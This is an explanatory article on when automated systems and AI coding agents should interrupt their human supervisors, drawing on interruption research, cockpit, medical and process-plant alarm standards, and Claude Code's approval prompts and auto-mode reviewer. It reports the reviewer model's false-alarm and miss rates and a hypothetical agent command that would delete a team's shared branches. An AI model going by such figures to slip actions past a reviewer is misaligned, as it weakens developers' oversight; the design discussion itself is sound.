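# Interruption costs and alert consequences: when an automated system or AI agent should call on its human supervisor

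## What happens when an automated system interrupts the person supervising it?

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots, power station operators and people who look after industrial robots increasingly work this way. A software developer who hands a job to an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own) has much the same role. The person has other things to do and could not follow every step anyway, so the system has to call for attention now and then. Each call interrupts the person's other work, but it may prevent something worse.

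### The supervisor's job

The term "supervisory control" comes from the management of people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator of an automated system to a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. They divide the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. Their simplest example is a lift operator who occasionally overrides the automatic doors, pressing a button to hold them open for an approaching passenger.

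Monitoring is the hard step because a complex system that acts partly on its own produces more events than one person can be aware of. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the supervisor may be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. They therefore want the system to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, such as failures. One person often supervises many automatic subsystems at once, and Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, counts discovering that a subsystem has failed or finished among the supervisor's basic tasks. Supervisors learn much of this from alarms, which Stanton and Baber (1995), in *Alarm-initiated activities*, call a significant part of the interface between operator and system.

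Handling alerts can also take up the time that automation frees. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) gives an example from Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships. During a 1996 exercise, the sailors who label radar contacts as friend, foe or neutral received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About nine in ten were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds to review and acknowledge. Alerts that called for action took 30 to 60 seconds. At those rates, a sailor would need between 7.5 and 15 seconds to handle alerts for every 11.5 seconds on watch. The middle of that range leaves almost no time to look at the radar picture.

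### One developer, one command

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal log of incidents. A developer tells the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history. Some branches exist only on the developer's own machine, while others sit on a server the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and prepares a command to delete them, but the developer may have meant only the local branches. Suppose the developer has by now started reviewing a colleague's code. The review is then the primary task, and anything from the agent is an interruption.

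The agent can call on the developer in several ways. An alert is any signal that calls for attention, and the simplest kind does only that. For example, Claude Code can send a desktop notification when it needs input. According to Anthropic's guide to the feature, this lets the developer switch to other tasks without checking the terminal. The developer only has to notice the notification and decide whether to go and look at the terminal.

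An agent asks a clarification question when it lacks information, such as whether the developer meant only the local branches or also the ones on the server. It requests approval when it needs a decision about one specific action, such as whether it may run a particular command. In Claude Code, both halt the agent until the developer answers, however long that takes. According to Anthropic's documentation, clarification questions are multiple choice, with two to four options each. An approval request shows the tool and the exact input, and the developer can allow it, edit it first, allow it along with all matching commands in future, or refuse and give a reason.

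A question about the branch command states the ambiguity plainly to the one person who can resolve it. An approval request leaves it inside a line of code, so the developer has to read the line, notice that it reaches the shared server, and remember that this was not intended. A developer in a hurry might answer either one carelessly, but carelessly approving the command deletes other people's work.

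### Four outcomes and a short calculation

Whichever form the call takes, the agent must first decide whether to make it without knowing for certain whether the command would do harm. There are four possible outcomes, since the agent may call or not and the command may be harmful or not.

| | The agent asks | The agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The command would delete work that somebody needs | Hit | Miss |
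| The command is harmless | False alarm | Correct silence |

An agent with a given ability to tell good commands from bad can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic measured this trade-off in the automatic reviewer that can stand in for the developer in Claude Code. The reviewer blocks a command instead of asking about it, but the four outcomes are the same. A fast first filter, told to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check re-examined what the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions, whereas the harmless actions came from a sample of 10,000.

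Neither error rate is enough to decide whether a particular request is worth making, because a miss and a false alarm are not equally harmful. The usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's gain or loss multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, one such command in a hundred would destroy work that takes ten hours to redo, a request takes two minutes of the developer's time, and the developer catches every bad command.

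- Run the command without asking: 1/100 × 600 minutes = 6 minutes lost on average.
- Ask first: 2 minutes lost every time.

Asking saves four minutes on average. If the lost work took only one hour to redo, not asking would lose 0.6 minutes on average, and asking would take more time than it saved.

The calculation assumes that the developer catches every bad command, which is generous. A hit prevents harm only if the developer rejects the command. If the developer stops only some of the bad commands, a request saves six minutes multiplied by the share stopped (the reviewer detection rate). When that share is below one in three, the request takes more time than it saves.

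Formal models of interruption measure its cost differently, but they share the rule that a system should interrupt when the expected benefit of having the person's attention now exceeds the cost of taking it. The agent could instead ask in twenty minutes, when the developer has finished the review, so the comparison also depends on the cost of delay. That cost is close to zero for a question about old branches, but it may outweigh everything else when a self-driving car is unsure about the road ahead.

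### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

The designers of a system that interrupts its supervisor must decide who controls the timing. McFarlane's taxonomy of interruption, in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1997), lists four options: immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled. McFarlane and Latorella illustrate them with a person who supervises a robotic driver while chatting with a passenger.

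Under immediate interruption, the robot interrupts the conversation whenever it needs to and requires an immediate response. McFarlane and Latorella guess that this would suit the robotic driver because driving errors are more serious than conversational ones.

Under negotiated interruption, the robot signals that it needs the supervisor, who then chooses when to respond. The desktop notification from the coding agent works like this. When a message lasts only a second, however, choosing when to hear it can be more trouble than hearing it, as an experiment by Katz (1995) on telephone call waiting showed. One version of the service interrupted the conversation for about a second to give the new caller's name. The other only beeped, and the user had to press a button to hear the name. Participants preferred the automatic version three to one and found the button far more disruptive.

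In mediated interruption, messages reach the supervisor through a go-between. The robot contacts the supervisor's handheld computer, which decides when and how to deliver the message. People did this job before software did. McFarlane and Latorella describe the White House Communications Agency, whose announcer introduces the president at public speeches and must get every name right. When the plane lands, aides bring last-minute changes to the list of names, so the agency places a second team member between them and the announcer to pass the changes on in an orderly way.

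Claude Code now also has an intermediary between the agent and the developer. In Manual mode, the tool asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, which Anthropic's documentation lists as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions instead and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer route or asking the developer directly, and the tool returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

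A person who delegates to a mediator must then supervise it, and McFarlane and Latorella warn that a badly designed mediator can be more disruptive than the interruptions it handles. Auto mode also carries the risk that the reviewing model will miss a dangerous command, which then runs without the developer being notified.

Scheduled interruption limits the robot to interrupting at fixed times, such as once every 15 minutes. McFarlane and Latorella give the example of a university physicist whose students kept coming in from a nearby lab. After a time management course, the physicist posted a timetable on the office door that allowed questions of up to five seconds from 8 to 10 a.m., questions of up to five minutes until noon, and meetings on demand from 1 to 3 p.m. Time spent on high-priority work rose from 28 minutes a day to 2 hours 19 minutes. This is one person's record, but an agent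 could save up its questions for an agreed hour in the same way.

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four methods of interrupting people on 36 volunteers. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch figures jumping from a building. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 figures jumped and 80 small matching puzzles arrived. An open puzzle hid the game, which kept running. In the immediate version, each puzzle appeared as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced the puzzle and the player chose when to open it. The mediated version generally held puzzles back until few figures were in the air, and the scheduled version delivered them every 25 seconds.

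Negotiation produced the best performance overall, but participants finished the puzzles soonest with immediate interruption, so McFarlane recommends it where small delays are critical. One participant, for example, saved 80 of 118 figures with no interruptions, 65 with negotiation, 46 with either immediate or mediated interruption, and 39 with scheduled interruption.

Mediation's poor results probably reflect the limits of this mediator more than of mediators in general, since it judged the player's workload only by counting figures on the screen. The players could also hardly miss the flash, whereas a developer may be in another room when a notification appears, and delaying a puzzle harmed nobody. The result therefore applies best to calls that can wait a little and that the person is sure to notice.

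### What the alert does, and what happens without an answer

The robotic driver and the video game need different methods because an alert has two separate kinds of consequence, and people who classify alerts may be thinking of either one.

One effect of an interruption is to take some of the person's attention. This is unavoidable because, as McCrickard, Czerwinski and Bartram (2003) observe in *Introduction*, every notification system needs at least some of the user's attention to succeed. The effect ranges from a moment's distraction to errors in the work that follows. McFarlane describes an extreme case, in which a Northwest Airlines crew was preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller called during the preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The message was legitimate and the aircraft worked perfectly, but after taking the call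 the crew never went back to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps properly, and crashed.

The other kind of consequence is what happens if nobody responds, and alarm designers prioritize alerts by how serious this would be. That seriousness need not match how much the alert disrupts the supervisor, since ignoring an alert that takes only a second to deal with can have grave results.

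The consequences of an ignored request or alarm also depend on what the system does while it waits. If a developer ignores a coding agent's request for permission to delete branches, the agent stays paused, the branches survive, and the only loss is time. If a plant operator ignores an alarm, the plant generally keeps running. In the nuclear power stations that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, the safety system responds to the most extreme abnormalities without waiting for the operators. It inserts boron rods and injects coolant, and then the operators take over. Pausing is the cautious default for a coding agent that has not started a deletion, but it is much less cautious for one that is halfway through moving a live database.

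## What does an interruption cost the person interrupted?

The branch-deletion example counted only the two minutes the developer takes to answer the agent's request. It left out the effect on the code review. The developer has to notice the message, understand it, leave the review, and find their place again when they return, and something can go wrong at every step. Latorella (1999), in *Investigating Interruptions*, built a model of this sequence and tested parts of it on airline pilots in a NASA flight simulator.

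### From the alert back to the work

The model starts with a person working through a familiar procedure, a series of separate tasks in a fixed order. An interruption then arrives in two parts, a signal and the task it calls for.

At the detection stage, the person notices the signal. At the interpretation stage, they work out what it requires, and from then on they have to keep both tasks in mind. At the integration stage, they fit the new task in with the old one by breaking off, either doing the new task or deciding when to do it, and then resuming the original procedure at the right point.

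Latorella identifies one kind of effect for each stage and a fourth for everything afterwards. The four effects have names that are near-synonyms in ordinary English, but each has its own meaning and measures.

| Effect | When it arises | What happens to the primary task | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Detection | Attention, and perhaps the eyes, move to the signal | Eye movements, electrical activity in the brain |
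| Distraction | Interpretation | Working out the signal takes up attention and memory | Time until the person acknowledges the signal |
| Disturbance | Integration | Progress stops | Time to start the new task, errors in it, time to resume the old one |
| Disruption | The rest of the procedure | Earlier effects carry forward | Errors in the procedure, total time |

Many alerts never get as far as integration. Suppose the agent's question about the branches arrives while the developer is reading a colleague's code. A developer wearing headphones may not hear the chime, which Latorella calls oblivious dismissal. In unintentional dismissal, the developer hears the chime but never works out what it was for. In intentional dismissal, the developer reads the message and decides to carry on with the review. In preemptive integration, the developer switches to the terminal at once without considering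 whether this is a good moment. In intentional integration, the developer thinks about both jobs and plans when to do the new one, perhaps at the end of the current file.

An alert interferes more with the review the further the developer goes in handling it. An unnoticed chime has no effect, while a message that the developer reads and sets aside has already caused diversion and distraction. Weighing the two jobs also takes attention, but an observer can't tell a developer who does this and then answers immediately from one who switches by reflex, and the agent's log would show a prompt reply in either case.

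Latorella limits the model to step-by-step procedures and excludes continuous monitoring, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. Interruptions can be dangerous during monitoring too. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* describes the crash of an L-1011 airliner in December 1972, whose crew became preoccupied with a faulty landing gear light and failed to notice that someone had accidentally disconnected the autopilot. The problem was that nobody was watching the aircraft's flight path, not that anyone had lost their place in a checklist.

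### McFarlane's eight factors

McFarlane's four methods of coordinating an interruption make up only one factor in a taxonomy of eight. McFarlane and Latorella present the taxonomy as a map for designers, with less detail about mental processes than the stage model but a wider range of influences. Applied to the branch question, it looks like this:

| Factor | In the branch example |
|---|---|
| Source of the interruption | The coding agent (it could also be a colleague, or the developer's own thoughts) |
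| Characteristics of the person | How well this developer handles several tasks, and how willing they are to stop |
| Method of coordination | Negotiated, since the developer can leave the notification for later |
| Meaning | A request for a decision (others are reminders or warnings) |
| Method of expression | The wording, and how insistently the notification appears |
| Channel | The developer's screen, with no other person in between |
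| Activity that the interruption changes | Reviewing a colleague's code |
| Effect | The developer stops reading and may lose the thread |

McFarlane's list of possible effects is broader than Latorella's. An interruption can change what a person is doing, where their attention is, which memories come easily to mind and how aware they are of their own progress. It can reduce their control over the activity. It can also change their relations with other people, or move a joint activity to its next stage.

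McFarlane judges a change of activity by the person's goals, so none of these changes is harmful by definition. Staff in one office that Rouncefield and colleagues studied in 1994 regarded interruptions from customers as the real work and the interrupted paperwork as a burden. Interruptions can also improve memory. Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people recall the details of interrupted tasks better than those of tasks they were allowed to finish. But remembering a task well is different from remembering its next step, which Latorella's pilots tended to forget.

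### Fourteen pilots and a call from the tower

Latorella recruited 14 working airline pilots, each with at least 5,000 flying hours, for two days in a simulator resembling a Boeing 737. They flew approaches to a fictitious airport based on San Francisco. During each descent they carried out three procedures made up of ordinary cockpit tasks, such as tuning radios, announcing the arrival time to passengers and running through checklists. Each procedure had a quiet stretch of the flight set aside for it, and the busy stretch that followed served as its deadline.

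Each pilot completed 36 procedures with an interruption and 12 without. The interruption was an instruction from air traffic control, such as a new runway, speed or altitude, that arrived when the pilot reached a particular keystroke. The pilot had to acknowledge the instruction and enter it into the flight computer.

Pilots took about seven seconds to acknowledge a call and another five to begin acting on it. They made roughly one error for every six interrupting tasks. In the procedures themselves, they averaged 0.34 errors without an interruption and 0.52 with one. This is a 53% increase in the average number of errors. Latorella describes it as a 53% greater likelihood of error, which is a different measure because a pilot could make several errors in one procedure.

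Some of the errors would be serious in a real aircraft. Pilots failed to tune the radio to the control tower's frequency in 2.9% of uninterrupted runs and 17.5% of runs in which a call had come earlier in the procedure. A pilot on the wrong frequency may miss an urgent instruction. Pilots also omitted the final descent checklist in 1.8% of uninterrupted runs and 8.4% of interrupted ones. Latorella chose these examples for their importance, and notes that many of the other errors, such as doing two steps in the wrong order, would be harmless in normal flying.

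The interruptions did not slow the pilots down. A procedure with an interrupting task inside it took 111.0 seconds on average, while the same procedure and task done separately added up to 112.6 seconds. The difference is small and statistically weak, but Latorella had expected interruptions to make the work slower. The pilots may have hurried to meet the deadline, and that haste may have caused some of the extra errors. A study that measured only time would have found no harm from these interruptions.

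The form of the message mattered too. *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998) reports a part of the same experiment that compared spoken instructions with text on a screen. The instructions arrived while the pilot was either listening to a recorded airport bulletin or reading information from the flight computer.

| Primary task | Interruption | Errors per procedure | Seconds from acknowledging the call to acting on it |
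|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Speech | 0.96 | 12.0 |
| Listening | Text | 0.29 | 23.7 |
| Reading | Speech | 0.39 | 10.2 |
| Reading | Text | 0.21 | 11.0 |

A spoken message during a spoken bulletin was by far the worst combination for the procedure. When the message was text, pilots could acknowledge it, hear the rest of the bulletin and then return to the instruction, which was still on the screen. The delay was longer, however, which could be serious if the instruction were urgent. Each combination had only 28 trials, so the ranking of the three better ones is uncertain. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, found a similar trade-off in experiments with a cockpit display that warns of nearby aircraft. Audible alerts drew attention to the traffic quickly but disrupted whatever else the person was doing.

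### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton's memory-for-goals theory, published in 2002, is the usual explanation for how the pilots could forget a radio frequency despite knowing their procedures well. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep task* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory before testing it against a rival.

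According to the theory, every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal guides what a person does. Bringing a goal to mind repeatedly strengthens it. During an interruption, the person attends to something else, so the old goal's activation decays. To resume the task, the person has to make the old goal more active than competing goals, including those for steps already completed. This takes time, and when it fails, the person repeats or skips a step.

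Cues can help people recover from an interruption. Unlike a half-written line of text, a half-heard recording doesn't show where the person stopped, which may be one reason interrupted listening went so badly for the pilots. Software can also supply cues. McFarlane and Latorella mention a 1986 program that always displayed a list of the user's interrupted activities.

Even a momentary interruption can make someone lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the student answered a simple question about a letter and a digit on the screen. For U, the student decided whether one character was underlined or in italics, and for R, whether one was red or yellow. After L the sequence began again. Because the steps spelled a word,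 every student effectively knew their order by heart, and a sheet with the rules stayed in view.

About every six steps, the screen changed and the student had to type a few characters before continuing. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds on average, about as long as one step of the main task, and doubled the rate of sequence errors (steps done out of order) on the first step afterwards. Typing four took 4.4 seconds and tripled the rate. By the second step after the interruption, the error rate had returned to normal.

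The students answered the questions as accurately as before, but they were more likely to do the wrong step. If the result carries over to code review, a developer who glances away to approve a command would judge each function as well as ever but might skip one. The task was deliberately confusing, with every item on the screen relevant to several steps, so the doubling and tripling may not apply to work that offers better cues. Even so, an approval request isn't necessarily harmless just because it takes three seconds to answer.

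### Does it get worse with more interruptions?

A supervisor of AI agents may face many interruptions in an hour, as hospital staff already do. Radović and colleagues cite rates of up to 23 an hour in intensive care and emergency medicine. They also cite an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in which the probability of a medication error rose with each additional interruption. Unlike the simulator and UNRAVEL results, this evidence comes from work with real patients. However, the interruptions were not assigned at random, so a difficult patient or a chaotic shift might have caused both the interruptions and the errors.

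Experiments disagree about whether more frequent interruptions do more harm. Speier and colleagues (1999) gave people management problems, such as ranking warehouses by cost, and interrupted them either four or twelve times per problem. Those interrupted twelve times took longer and made more errors. But Monk (2004) found that people resumed their task faster when they were interrupted every 10 seconds than every 30.

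The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Speier and colleagues measured performance on the whole problem, while Monk measured it at the moment people resumed the task. Radović and colleagues measured both in one experiment. Participants worked through a five-step task similar to UNRAVEL, and a letter-sorting task interrupted them in either 25% or 75% of the rounds, once or three times in each interrupted round.

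Both groups with interruptions in 75% of rounds resumed faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest interruptions. But the group with the most interruptions was slower than all the others in rounds without interruptions. Memory-for-goals theory predicts improvement in both kinds of round, since frequent resumption should strengthen the goals of the main task. The results fit better with the rival idea that people who expect interruptions change how they work to be ready for them, which slows them down even when no interruption comes.

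If a developer works more slowly all afternoon because an agent might call at any moment, counting only the minutes spent on the agent's requests will underestimate the time lost.

### When interruptions do little harm, or even help

McFarlane and Latorella describe work by Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1997) in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and lowered it on complex ones. People's minds had wandered during the simple tasks, and the interruptions made them concentrate. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports no overall decline in the quality of the choices people made after an interruption, and no sign that they gathered information differently. It attributes this to people remembering part of what they had learned before the interruption and building on it. Interruptions may do less harm to choices than to procedures, because someone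 who forgets one fact can still choose well, while someone who forgets the tower frequency has missed a step.

The cost of an interruption depends partly on its timing. Latorella's pilots took 8.5 seconds to start the new task when a call came in the middle of a cockpit task, and 4.7 seconds when it came between two tasks. They seem to have finished what they were doing first. The timing made no reliable difference to errors in the rest of the procedure. *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task* (Botvinick and Bylsma, 2005) tests the prediction that people slip more often after a distraction toward the middle of a subtask. Each participant made 50 cups of coffee.

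Waiting for a gap between tasks does not make an interruption safe, either. Latorella's pilots made more procedural errors when a call came between two unrelated tasks than between two closely linked ones. Perhaps pilots remember the next task more easily when it is linked to the last one, while nothing about the flight computer reminds them to make a radio call. If so, the best moment to interrupt depends on how obvious the next step will be when the person returns.

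Similarity between the two tasks can also make an interruption worse. In experiments that McFarlane and Latorella review, Czerwinski, Chrisman and Rudisill (1991) found that the more an interruption resembled the primary task, the less people remembered about the primary task afterwards. Gillie and Broadbent (1989) found weaker evidence in the same direction and attributed it to interference in memory. Latorella found no effect of similarity among pilots, so the question is unsettled. If the effect is real, a developer reading one piece of code may remember less of it after a coding agent asks about another.

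Czerwinski and colleagues also tried giving people 30 seconds' warning. It made no significant difference at first, but when they repeated the experiment and told participants to expect a memory test, the warning removed most of the harm from similarity. Apparently people have to know that they can use the warning to memorize their place.

A person who can choose when to switch tasks has a chance to prepare. Storch (1992) interrupted people doing data entry with on-screen messages, telephone calls and visitors. The messages, which forced people to stop at once, were the most disruptive, and the calls had no measurable effect. McFarlane and Latorella suggest that people let the telephone ring a few times while they memorised where they were. A dialog box that blocks all other work until the user clicks "allow" leaves no time to do this or to finish a line.

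### What is easy to measure and what is not

Time and errors are the best-measured effects of an interruption, and they need to be measured together, because counting only time assumes that the interruption causes no errors. In an invented example, a request takes a developer two minutes to answer and adds 0.18 errors to their review, the same increase as among Latorella's pilots. If each error takes ten minutes to find and fix, the errors add 1.8 minutes on average, for a total of 3.8 minutes, nearly double the time spent answering. The pilots' figure shouldn't be used for real estimates about developers, because the jobs have little in common.

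Errors are also hard to count when work doesn't follow a set procedure. Latorella and Altmann could record a skipped step because they had written the list of steps. A code review has no such list, and two good reviewers may read the same files in different orders.

Strain is even harder to measure. Cohen (1980), cited by McFarlane and Latorella, found that interruptions people can neither predict nor control cause stress, which can impair their performance afterwards. Questionnaires and physiological sensors can detect some of this. Latorella's pilots wore sensors in the simulator, but Latorella left those recordings for a separate analysis. There is also no obvious way to weigh stress against lost time. If people keep up their speed and accuracy by trying harder, the usual measures will show no effect from the interruptions.

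An interruption can also make a person lose an insight, which is even harder to measure. A developer reviewing a colleague's code may be about to notice that two functions contradict each other when the agent asks a question. If the thought never comes back, the review will lack that comment, and the developer won't know anything is missing.

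## How are alerts ranked by the harm that follows if nobody responds?

Designers of alarm systems sort alerts into consequence classes, which rank them by how bad the outcome could be if nobody responds and how soon it could happen. For example, an airliner's crew might need three seconds to read either a warning that the plane is about to hit a hill or a message that a spare sensor has failed. Both alerts break the crew's concentration, but the crew can safely ignore only the message about the sensor.

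Most of these rankings amount to a grid with severity down the side, the time left to act along the top, and a priority in each cell. Engineers usually fill in the grid long before any alarm sounds, without knowing what the operator will be doing when it does.

### Cockpit alerts

In the United States, makers of airliners must comply with *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a Federal Aviation Administration rule that divides alerts for the flight crew into three classes. A warning is for conditions the crew must notice and respond to immediately. A caution is for conditions the crew must notice immediately but can respond to later. An advisory is for conditions the crew needs to know about and may have to respond to later. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green.

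Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide to complying with the rule, the two classes typically use the same kinds of signal. A caution therefore interrupts pilots about as forcefully as a warning, even though they can respond to it later. An advisory usually appears only as text, in a place the crew checks periodically.

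An alert about nearby ground can belong to either of the top two classes. It may start as a caution and become what the FAA calls a time-critical warning, which takes precedence over all other warnings. A time-critical warning needs its own tone or voice message, such as a spoken "pull up", because the pilots would have to look for the cause of a general alarm. Some alerts also move up a class in certain phases of flight.

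The rule defines its classes entirely by time. The word "require" implies severity, since a condition requires an immediate response only if waiting would do serious harm. The manufacturer has to work out which conditions those are.

### Alarms at the bedside

The international standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, deals with severity more openly. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* reproduces its guidance on priorities, which rest mainly on how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would begin if nobody corrected the problem. The guidance distinguishes three speeds:

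- Immediate problems are likely to injure or kill the patient within seconds to several minutes. Examples are a heart that has stopped and an extreme shortage of oxygen in the blood.
- Prompt problems do no injury until at least several to many minutes have passed. Examples are a mild shortage of oxygen and high or low blood pressure.
- Delayed problems cause injury only after many minutes to hours. One example is the failure of a pump that keeps a patient supplied with intravenous fluids.

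A nurse who is changing a dressing when the fluid pump fails can probably finish the dressing before responding. If the same pump were delivering a drug that kept up the patient's blood pressure, the failure could belong in a class that requires a faster response, so a manufacturer has to consider how hospitals will use the device. BSI's *Medical electrical equipment* notes that the standard defines the classes but does not assign a priority to any particular alarm condition.

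The guidance tells manufacturers to choose the lowest priority their risk analysis allows, and says that many types of equipment need no high-priority alarms. An alarm's priority only suggests how fast to respond, and the clinician makes the final judgement. For machines that can injure a patient faster than anyone could react, the guidance recommends automatic protection, like the safety systems in nuclear power stations.

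*When is an Alarm not an Alarm* (O'Brien, 2018) describes draft notes for an amendment to the standard that link an alarm's priority to the caregiver's other work. A high-priority alarm requires the caregiver to interrupt that work, and a medium-priority alarm requires them to replan it. Alarm schemes rarely make this link, but the notes don't quantify the burden this places on the caregiver.

### Process plants and their alarm budgets

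Refineries, chemical works and power stations use two main references for alarms: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Each plant sets its own alarm priorities in a review called rationalization. According to exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, priority indicates how urgently the operator should respond, and its usefulness depends on how often the plant uses each level.

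*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) gives the example of an operator who switches on a pump to fill a tank but has left the valve closed, so the pump overheats and sets off an alarm. Low priority might be enough for this alarm if the worst outcome is a damaged pump in half an hour. The same alarm on a pump that cools a reactor might deserve high priority, because the harm would be greater and could come sooner.

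Process engineers also limit the total number of alarms, which the aviation and medical schemes do not. EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and cure high alarm rates* explains why this is about right. The operator has to detect the alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, do it, and check whether it worked. At one alarm every ten minutes, the operator generally still has time for other duties.

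The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with actual figures from industry. The last row of the table gives each daily total multiplied by the share of alarms that are high priority.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
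| Low / medium / high priority (%) | 80 / 15 / 5 | 25 / 40 / 35 | 25 / 40 / 35 | 25 / 40 / 35 |
| High-priority alarms per day | 7 | 420 | 525 | 700 |

An operator who follows the guide would see about seven high-priority alarms a day, while an operator in oil and gas would see one every three and a half minutes. The industry figures are probably less precise than they look. All the industries have exactly the same priority shares, which suggests a single pooled estimate. The multiplication also assumes that the shares describe the alarms that sounded. As exida points out, a plant can count either those or the alarms engineers have configured in the control system, and the two may differ widely. A single faulty sensor that goes off all day can distort the count of alarms that sounded.

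Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives a looser target of fewer than 288 alarms a day and recommends action above 432, or three every ten minutes. It also recommends action when high-priority alarms exceed 15% of the total.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers in the United States receive alerts about aircraft that are too close together, too low or heading for an occupied runway. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) proposes four priorities for these alerts, based on a review of incident reports and interviews with three former controllers. One recalled that conflict and low-altitude alerts went off 100 times a day with the same beep, so the controller had to look at the display to tell them apart.

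*Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) keeps the four levels. Priority 1 is for immediate danger, such as an imminent near mid-air collision. Priority 2 is for a risk of harm that will soon need the controller's intervention, such as a predicted conflict between two aircraft. Priority 3 is for information that may call for intervention, and priority 4 is for diagnostic messages and equipment failures, such as a radar outage.

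Priority is one of 15 properties in their framework for designing alerts. Another is disruptiveness, the degree to which an alert interferes with the controller's other tasks. They argue that only extremely urgent alerts should interfere. Controllers score each property from 0 to 5, first for its importance to a proposed alert and later for how well a prototype achieves it. Designers therefore take an alert's effect on the controller into account, but they can't compare a disruptiveness score of 4 with the harm from a missed conflict.

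Conflict Probe, a tool controllers already use to predict when aircraft will come too close together, also takes probability into account. If a conflict is certain, the tool alerts the controller 20 minutes ahead. It gives less notice of less likely conflicts, down to a minimum of 10 minutes. The scale is linear, so a conflict with a 50% probability would produce an alert about 15 minutes ahead. Many unlikely conflicts will presumably have disappeared before the alert is due, so the controller never has to think about them.

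### Same harm, different deadline

Time can change an alert's priority even when the possible harm stays the same.

| Possible harm | Little time left | More time left |
|---|---|---|
| An airliner hits the ground | Time-critical warning | Caution |
| Two aircraft collide | Priority 1 (imminent near miss) | Priority 2 (predicted conflict) |
| A patient suffers injury or death | Immediate (seconds to several minutes) | Delayed (many minutes to hours) |

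A predicted collision has lower priority than an imminent one because the controller can finish giving another aircraft its instructions before responding, not because the collision matters less. Alerts in the right-hand column can move left if nobody responds, so the system has to keep checking them.

A coding agent's request to delete branches would be severe without being urgent, because the agent pauses until it has an answer.

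### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive summarizes its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

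According to the full investigation report, published in 1997, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers had given high priority to 87% of the alarms in the control system. If the alarms that sounded had the same mix of priorities, an operator who looked only at high-priority alarms would still have had about 240 to deal with. At EEMUA's recommended 5%, there would have been about 14.

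Better priorities might have helped the operators find the alarms that showed where the trouble was. But even 14 urgent alarms in 11 minutes is a lot, and better priorities would not have opened the valve.

The speed of the alarms would probably have been a problem under any ranking. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked 45 volunteers to pick out four target messages from a scrolling list of alarms while also comparing rotated shapes. The targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, which arrived every one, four or eight seconds. People detected targets less well at one message per second than at the slower speeds, but the share of targets made no significant difference. Each combination of speed and share had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The messages also had no priority labels, so the experiment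 can't show how much good labels would have helped.

Stanton and colleagues also describe a less encouraging test by Sanquist and Fujita (1989). A new display showed alarms in red if they needed a response, yellow if they needed watching and green if they needed no action, and it removed 80% of the alarms. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than those using the older display. They may have been more thorough, or may have had to search for information that the missing alarms used to provide. Since the display changed both the colours and the number of alarms, the result can't be attributed to colour coding alone.

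### What a ranking cannot do

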